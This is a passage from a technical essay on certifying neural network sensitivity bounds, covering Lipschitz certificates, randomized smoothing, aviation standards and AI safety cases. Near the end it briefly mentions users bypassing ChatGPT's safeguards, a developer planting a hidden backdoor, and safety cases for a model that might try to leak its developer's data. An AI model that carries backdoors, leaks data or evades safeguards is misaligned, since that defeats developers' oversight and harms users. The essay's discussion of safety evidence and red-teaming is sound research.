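A Lipschitz certificate can also be exact. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a single score that is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the boundary. If the score's Lipschitz constant is 1, its absolute value at an input is at most the input's distance to the boundary. The two are equal if the score changes at rate 1 along the whole shortest path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe "signed distance classifiers", which aim for this equality. When a classifier achieves it, the certified radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, so no search is necessary.

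The certificates assume exact orthogonality as well as real arithmetic. If each of 100 successive matrices stretched some direction by 0.1 per cent, the Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.105 instead of 1, and the true safe radius could be nearly 10 per cent smaller than reported. Rounding adds a separate error because, as Murray observes, a network in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function.

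### Bounding the share of violating inputs

Another approach is to draw random inputs from the perturbation set and bound the share that could violate the requirement. Suppose an engineer runs the network on n random inputs and records the largest output change. If more than 0.1 per cent of all allowed inputs produced a larger change, the probability that none of the n samples was among them would be at most 0.999^n. For n = 4,603 this is below 1 per cent, so with 99 per cent confidence, at most 0.1 per cent of allowed inputs produce a larger change than the one recorded. The result doesn't depend on the size of the network or its number of input variables.

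But some inputs may exceed the record by a great deal, even when the network is not unusual. An example is the weighted sum of 784 pixels from the first section, whose exact maximum is 3.92. With 4,603 inputs drawn evenly from the perturbation set, the largest change in the sample will be about 0.3. The statement about one input in a thousand is true, yet the maximum is 13 times higher than the sample's largest change. Fewer than one input in 10^33 raises the sum by more than 1, so no feasible random sample would include such an input.

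Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee by using past cases to choose a threshold that the next case probably won't exceed. If the next case comes from the same source as 999 earlier ones, the chance that its output change exceeds all of theirs is at most 0.1 per cent. An attacker's input doesn't come from that source, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Smoothing also relies on random samples, but its certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, and the only randomness comes from estimating p. The sampling methods may estimate the violating share very precisely and still give no information about the worst violation.

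Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, acknowledge this weakness and try to bound the size of the violations as well. Their method estimates the range of every hidden neuron from random inputs and uses these ranges in a linear relaxation such as CROWN, where narrower ranges give tighter bounds. It produces perturbation sizes up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers, at a confidence of at least 99 per cent. Their argument about the size of the violations uses extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample. The CLEVER score has the same basis and weakness, so the larger perturbation sizes can't replace a certified bound in the threshold argument.

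Marzari and colleagues defend the probabilistic view by arguing that a worst-case verifier treats one isolated violation the same as a large unsafe region. This is a good reason to prefer the probabilistic view if the disturbance is sensor noise with a known distribution and a rare failure is tolerable, but a poor one if an attacker chooses the input.

### Transformers and attention

Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. Their self-attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average computed from all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

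An example with single numbers as tokens shows the cause. The tokens are t, a and −a, and the output for the first token is the average of all three, weighted in proportion to e^(t·t), e^(t·a) and e^(−t·a). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. If a = 10, moving t to 0.1 moves the output to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in t. If a = 100, moving t to 0.01 moves the output to about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change. The ratio grows with the square of a, so no constant bounds it for every input.

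A transformer usually normalises its vectors before each attention layer, which keeps them within a fixed range, and on any such range attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that this constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, and that this rate is accurate for texts of reasonable length. A text four times as long therefore doubles the bound for one layer. The number of layers is a larger problem, because their constants multiply. If each of 12 layers had a constant of 10, the combined bound would be a trillion, which is too large to be useful for almost any purpose.

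Kim and colleagues propose an attention layer that compares vectors by their distance instead of their product. Unlike standard attention, this layer has a Lipschitz constant, and they used a variant of it in a small language model. LipNeXt uses no attention. Relaxations can handle standard attention, and Ladner and colleagues report that the library behind α,β-CROWN supports transformers. But α,β-CROWN left many questions undecided even about the contest's tiny vision transformers.

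### Certificates for text

Text also needs a different perturbation set, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. An attacker replaces, inserts or deletes whole words, so the allowed inputs form a finite list. If a message has 20 words and each has five permitted substitutes, there are 100 ways to replace one word and 4,850 ways to replace one or two. An engineer can run the model on all of them and find the exact maximum, however large the model is. If every word may change, the list has about 3.7 quadrillion entries, which is too many to check.

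For each word, a relaxation can enclose the vectors of all its substitutes in a box. But the box also contains vectors that don't correspond to any word, which makes the bound looser.

Smoothing can delete words instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose each copy of the 20-word message keeps four random words. Replacing one word affects only the fifth of the copies that contain it, so a class with 75 per cent of the votes keeps at least 55 per cent and still wins. Replacing two words affects 37 per cent of the copies, so the class would need about 87 per cent of the original votes to guarantee that it still wins. The argument works for a model of any size that assigns messages to classes, such as a filter that accepts or rejects them. It doesn't bound what a model may write in an open-ended reply.

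For classifiers based on language models, the perturbation set can also be numerical. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to measurements of network traffic before the classifier sees them. On one dataset, the share of inputs that withstood an attack was up to 30 percentage points above the certified share. The paper attributes the difference to using only 200 votes per input. The attack may also account for part of it, since it was developed against a different kind of model and then transferred to this one. The certificates cover changes to the traffic measurements, not to the wording of a prompt.

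### Compact proofs for small transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network's inner workings could shorten a proof about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy.

The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list and gives its exact accuracy. There are about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and each further number multiplies the count by 64. A shorter proof describes how the network finds the largest number and bounds the error from what the description leaves out. In general, shorter proofs gave looser bounds, though proofs based on a more faithful description of the mechanism gave tighter bounds for their length. A major obstacle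 was that the network's weights contain many small errors that follow no pattern. A short proof has to assume these errors add up in the worst way, although in practice they largely cancel.

In 2024, Yip and colleagues extended the approach to the ReLU layer of a small transformer that performs modular addition. They interpret the layer as a numerical approximation of an integral, which lets them bound its behaviour without running it on every input.

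These proofs concern average accuracy over a finite list of inputs, and an accuracy of 95 per cent allows any error on the other 5 per cent. To bound sensitivity in the same way, a proof would have to limit the neglected errors at every allowed input. The networks studied so far are also thousands of times smaller than LipNeXt.

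## How certification practice and AI safety researchers treat bounds

Aircraft engineers have long used upper bounds where they can't compute an exact maximum. For example, software that controls an aircraft must finish each calculation before a deadline. Engineers rarely know exactly the longest time a calculation can take (its worst-case execution time), so they compute an upper bound and check that it is below the deadline. Regulators accept this reasoning, which is the threshold argument applied to time instead of output change. Guidance for neural networks is more cautious, and AI safety researchers disagree about how useful such bounds are.

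### Execution time as a precedent

A program's running time depends on the path it takes through its instructions. Suppose a loop runs ten times, and each pass takes either a short branch of 5 microseconds or a long one of 8. Assuming the long branch every time gives a bound of 80 microseconds. If code analysis shows that the long branch can occur at most three times, the bound falls to 3·8 + 7·5 = 59 microseconds. For a whole program, integer linear programming finds the slowest combination of branches that the known restrictions allow.

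The processor adds more uncertainty, because reading a number might take 1 cycle if it is in the cache, a small fast memory, and 100 cycles if it isn't. The analyser works out which data must be in the cache at each point and, on a simple processor, assumes the slow read wherever it can't prove the data is there. This loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Timing the program on many inputs gives only a lower bound on its worst-case time, just as an attack on a neural network gives only a lower bound on its maximum sensitivity. Wilhelm and colleagues note in a 2008 survey that engineers commonly call the upper bound the worst-case execution time.

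If the deadline is 100 microseconds, bounds of 80 and 59 both show that the task will meet it, but with the bound of 80 the engineers reserve processor time they could have given to another task.

Neural networks fit this precedent only in part. Aircraft programmers write code that is easy to analyse, with fixed limits on loops, and choose predictable processors. The resulting bounds are usually too high by tens of per cent, but the product of layer constants was about 11 times the exact value on Jordan and Dimakis's artificial data. Certified training also makes a network easier to analyse but lowers its accuracy, whereas a program with bounded loops can still compute the right answer.

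An execution-time bound also covers every input the program accepts, while most network certificates cover only inputs near one reference input. The program's deadline follows from the design of the aircraft's control system, but nobody can calculate in the same way how far a pedestrian detector's score may safely fall, or how rain and dirt can change its images.

If a timing bound turns out to be wrong and a program misses its deadline, a watchdog timer can detect this and restart the program, but no comparable device can detect that a disturbance has moved a network's output too far. It would have to know the output for the undisturbed input.

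The precedent is therefore strongest for a small controller whose sensors have known maximum errors and whose output is a physical quantity with a known safe range.

### What DO-333 asks of a proof

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to verify a program on inputs inside and outside its expected range. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them use mathematical proof instead of testing for some of this work. The method must be sound, and the developer must justify its assumptions. DO-333 doesn't require completeness, so a loose bound is acceptable if it is valid and below the limit.

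In work for NASA, Cofer and Miller illustrate such evidence on a flight guidance system with two channels, using theorem proving, model checking (which searches a system's possible states) and abstract interpretation. Interval arithmetic is one of the simplest forms of abstract interpretation, so aviation standards already allow the kind of reasoning behind network relaxations.

Developers also generally have to qualify a tool that produces formal evidence, which means showing that it is dependable, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. Formal tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA commissioned a study, which ran from 2014 to 2016, of whether they could be. Developers can usually avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output independently. Checkable proofs are therefore useful in certification, because a small checker should be far easier to qualify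 than a branch-and-bound solver with all its libraries.

### EASA's objectives for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists objectives for companies seeking approval and the kinds of evidence the agency expects to accept. Four of the objectives are most relevant here. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the component has to work.

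| Objective | What the applicant should do | Possible use of a sensitivity bound |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | set "robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels" | defines the limit and the perturbation set |
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | none, since these bounds concern average error on new data |
| LM-12 | verify the trained model's stability, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | proves that sensor noise has a limited effect |
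| LM-13 | verify the trained model's robustness "in adverse conditions" | covers small regions around difficult cases |

The guidance on LM-02 adds that "the level of the perturbation should be representative of the ODD", so an applicant can't choose a tiny ε just because the verifier finishes quickly at that size. The guidance also excludes networks that continue to learn in service, so the aircraft keeps using the weights that the certificate covers.

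EASA's terms differ from those in most verification papers. In the concept paper, stability concerns ordinary input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, while robustness concerns snow, fog, unusual inputs and attacks. Collins Aerospace (2023), an equipment manufacturer, similarly describes robustness as the response to inputs near the boundary of the operating domain. A "robustness certificate" in a research paper is therefore mainly evidence for LM-12, the stability objective.

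Covering the whole domain takes a lot of computation even for a small network. If a controller has five inputs and we divide each into 50 steps, there are 312.5 million cells. At a hundredth of a second per certificate, one processor would need about 36 days. Larger cells would reduce the number but loosen the bounds. An image input has too many cells to cover, so the guidance on LM-13 calls formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations".

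It also suggests using exact search to attack the network. A mixed-integer solver could look for damaging inputs, which the developer would add to the training data. Used this way, the solver gives only a lower bound on the network's maximum sensitivity. Any proofs about the old network don't apply to the retrained one, so the developer has to run the verifier again on the new weights.

The treatment of LM-04 shows what the agency does when a type of bound is vacuous. One classical formula bounds the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation by

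√((d·log(2n/d) + log(1/δ))/n).

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and d measures how many different patterns the family of models can fit. If d is one million and n is ten million, the bound is about 55 percentage points, which is useless for a yes-or-no classifier. Lowering it to 1 point takes about 125 billion examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and points to others that depend on test data instead of the model's complexity. With 100,000 fresh test examples, a standard inequality gives a margin of about half a point at 99 per cent confidence. But test data can't replace a sensitivity bound, because the test results reflect average behaviour and S* depends on the worst input.

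### Trials and unfinished standards

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on an industrial neural network for aviation in a project called ForMuLA. The network estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings. Its output is a number, so a requirement such as "sensor noise may change the estimate by at most 20 hours" (an invented figure) has the form S* ≤ T.

According to EASA's summary of the 2023 report, formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the concept paper's objectives, but the tools need to scale better. The trial is evidence that the methods can work on a real product, but weaker evidence that regulators would accept them for flight control, because maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground.

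The industry standard for such networks, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. The slides in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the seventh draft. Design assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and it excludes functions at levels A and B, where a worst-case proof would be most valuable.

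The slides describe the draft as performance-based because machine-learning safety "is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That wording fits a tolerated error rate better than a limit on the worst error. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target date of 31 December 2026.

European rules are also still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no human may be present. For a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote questions for applicants. One is how they verified that the model meets "generalisation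 and robustness properties", but the conference paper does not prescribe a method or a numerical limit.

Outside aviation, the University of York's 2021 AMLAS guidance covers how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. Developers following it derive performance and robustness requirements from the hazards of the whole system, and can use both tests and formal proofs as evidence that the model meets them. Those who rely on a proof must also justify how they translated the written safety requirement into a mathematical property. Neither a tighter bound nor the exact maximum would help justify that translation.

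### Quantitative guarantees for AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want such guarantees for much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that tests alone can't show this. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation by OpenAI. A developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. An attack could then run for years and yield only a small L even though S* is large.

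"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes combining a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that guarantees the system meets the specification in that model. Where feasible, the world model should overestimate the range of possible outcomes, much as a relaxation overestimates the range of a network's outputs.

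A sensitivity bound could be one step in such an argument. Suppose a verifier proves that camera noise can delay a car's braking by at most half a second. At 20 metres per second, the delay adds up to 10 metres to the stopping distance. If the coefficient of friction in the world model never falls below 0.4, braking takes at most another 51 metres, so the car stops within 61. It would stop sooner on most roads, but the loose bound is still enough to show that the car avoids an obstacle 70 metres away.

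The proposal accepts evidence weaker than a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues list three forms:

- a proof that the system always meets the specification in the model
- a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation
- an estimate of such an upper bound that converges as the computation continues

A bound on the size of an effect or on its probability can support a threshold argument. A guarantee that an estimate will eventually converge can't do so by itself, because it doesn't show how far off the estimate is when the computation stops. If the estimate after a week is one in a million, an engineer also needs a bound on its error at that point. Goodfellow's objection to the CLEVER score applies here too.

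Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent. This history is a good argument for calculation, but it doesn't favour exact maxima, since bridge engineers work with conservative loads and safety factors.

They acknowledge that testing can also give numbers, and say that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower would take about three million failure-free miles. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave differently once they are used to automated cars.

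### Heuristic estimates where proofs are out of reach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, doubts that proofs will ever give tight enough bounds for large networks and is looking for a substitute. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes "heuristic estimators", which treat quantities as unrelated until given an argument that they are connected, and then revise the estimate. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate, without proof, how often twin primes (primes that differ by two) occur.

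The weighted sum of 784 pixels from the first section shows the appeal of using an estimator instead of a proof. A proof has to allow for the sum's worst-case change of 3.92, while an estimator that treats the pixel shifts as independent would predict a typical change of about 0.14. The short proofs by Gross and colleagues were loose because they also had to allow for the worst case.

However, an attacker can produce the full 3.92. The estimate was correct for random noise but does not apply to the attack. ARC's best reply is that it wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe for a stated distribution of inputs, which is a different quantity from S*. Such an estimate may be the best evidence available where the only proved bound is vacuous. Its reliability still depends on the distribution, which would have to include the inputs that attackers will send.

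Experiments on this programme are at an early stage. In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformer language models. Extrapolating from the models' internal activations worked better than simple random sampling, but deliberately sampling inputs likely to produce the rare output did better than both.

ARC's objections to proofs apply mainly to those that give loose bounds or require too much computation. A method that gave tight bounds for large networks with little computation would resolve much of these objections and much of EASA's concern about scalability.

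### Unrealistic perturbation sets

Other objections would remain even if S* were easy to compute. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that papers on tiny perturbations seldom identify an attacker who would have to use them. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker may also be able to try ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong.

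An engineer may know the exact maximum for changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. But a sticker on the sign could change some pixels by 200 levels, which would put it outside the perturbation set, so the exact maximum is no more informative about the sticker than a loose bound would be.

Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small perturbations is a minimum requirement for a system that faces attackers. If the realistic set of perturbations contains the small one, its maximum is at least as large, so a violation in the small set proves that the system is unsafe in the realistic set too, which supports their argument. But a certificate for the small set does not rule out violations elsewhere in the realistic set.

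A better reply to the objection is to certify a different set of perturbations. For a controller, the maximum error on a sensor's data sheet justifies the size of the box around each input, and EASA, which requires a representative perturbation level, asks for the same sort of justification. Verifiers can also handle some image distortions and lists of substitute words. They can't cover everything a person might do to a road sign, because nobody has a mathematical description of that set. The objection is therefore strong for open-ended attacks on cameras and weak for bounded sensor noise.

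### Proofs about models of the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes a broader objection to guaranteed safe AI. He argues that proofs apply to symbols and models, and that models of people, cells or cities are too rough to support strong guarantees about what an AI system will do to them. He adds that the starting conditions are hard to measure accurately enough, and that a proof cannot show that a physical device still matches its verified design, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

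In the braking example, the proof assumed a friction coefficient of at least 0.4. On ice it may be 0.1, and the car then needs about 204 metres to brake instead of 51. The safety claim is false in that case even though the network's certificate is still true, and replacing the bound on the delay with its exact maximum would not change that.

Supporters can answer that Dalrymple and colleagues define every guarantee relative to a world model and ask for a conservative one. Engineers already certify aircraft using models of weather and metal fatigue that they know are imperfect. This is a good reply where a simple worst case exists, as it does for friction. It is much less convincing for a claim that an AI system will never help anyone cause a pandemic, because nobody knows how to write a world model that is conservative enough to trust and precise enough to support a proof.

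Dickson's objection is weaker against a plain sensitivity claim. A network is a mathematical object, so a proof about its output needs a model of the computer's arithmetic, not of biology or human behaviour. Uncertainty about the world arises later, when the engineer chooses the limit T and argues that an output change within it is harmless.

That choice may be impossible for some harms. A language model can write a fluent, polite answer that persuades a patient to stop taking a medicine, and no obvious number in its output measures the harm. A developer could train a second network to score replies for danger and bound the change in the score, but the exact maximum would then describe the scorer, including its mistakes. A system that gives the same harmful answer to every version of a question has a sensitivity of zero.

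### The incompleteness argument

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

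Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a fixed formal system that never proves a false statement and whose proofs a program can list one by one. The theorem says that, once n is large enough, this system can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

If it could do so for n = 1,000,000, a short program could list the system's proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x in it. The program might need 10,000 bits for the rules of the formal system and a few dozen more to specify n. So x would have a complexity of little more than 10,000, although the system had proved that this complexity exceeds a million. This is a version of a theorem Chaitin published in 1974, with P(x) added.

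The proof is valid, but the theorem only rules out proving both that the output complies and that the string is very complex. A safety case needs only the proof of compliance. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove compliance, P(x), without proving anything about complexity, K(x).

A simple policy, under which a binary string complies if its first digit is 1, shows the error. Half the strings of every length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and most of them are highly complex. Yet a verifier can check any string by reading one digit. A rule that a steering command must stay below 10 degrees is just as easy to check for a given output, however complicated the camera image was.

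Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. But if the formal system couldn't prove P(x), there would be no proof to attach.

If a ReLU network's weights are rational numbers and the perturbation set is a box, branch and bound in exact arithmetic can decide in finite time whether the network's maximum sensitivity is within any given rational limit. Every such network that meets its limit therefore has a proof that it does, even if its weights look random, so incompleteness is not an obstacle here. The proof may be far too long to find, which is the complexity problem discussed in the earlier section.

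Some questions about systems that may run forever are undecidable. A recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, can simulate any computer program if it computes with exact fractions and has unlimited time, so no verifier can decide for every such network whether its output will ever exceed a limit. An engineer can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to a fixed number of steps, such as the number the network runs during a flight.

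### Frontier models

General-purpose AI systems raise all these difficulties together. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which followed a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, sets out research priorities for making them safe. It defines verification as "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification", which includes arguments from tests as well as proofs.

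They also call for better quantitative risk assessment to "reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins". Loose bounds create the same need, since an engineer who doesn't know the maximum has to allow for the gap between it and the bound. But the risk thresholds they discuss mostly concern what a system can do, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack, which a bound on output change doesn't measure.

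A frontier safety case is a structured argument that a developer can use or release one of the most capable models at an acceptable risk. The published examples are mostly sketches and templates. Goemans and colleagues (2024) give a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks because it fails tests that stand in for them. Korbak and colleagues (2025) consider a model that might try to leak data from the company that built it. A red team, which plays the attacker, tries to defeat the company's safeguards, and the company extrapolates cautiously from the result. Clymer and colleagues (2025) assess safeguards against misuse by how much effort a red team needs to get past them.

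As of October 2026, no published frontier safety case appears to rest on a worst-case sensitivity bound. A red team's best result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and the developer adds an allowance for stronger attackers in place of a proven upper bound. If the red team succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts and the developer assumes 5 per cent, the extra 4 points reflect a judgement about how much better an attacker could do, which may be sensible but is not proven.

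Better verifiers alone wouldn't bring certified bounds into AI safety cases soon. Exact verification is still difficult for vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, and for open-ended text, developers would also have to agree on an output measure, a perturbation set and a limit. A safety case could use certified bounds sooner for a small component, such as a message filter certified by word-deletion smoothing. It could cite that certificate directly, but would need other evidence about attackers who rewrite the whole message.
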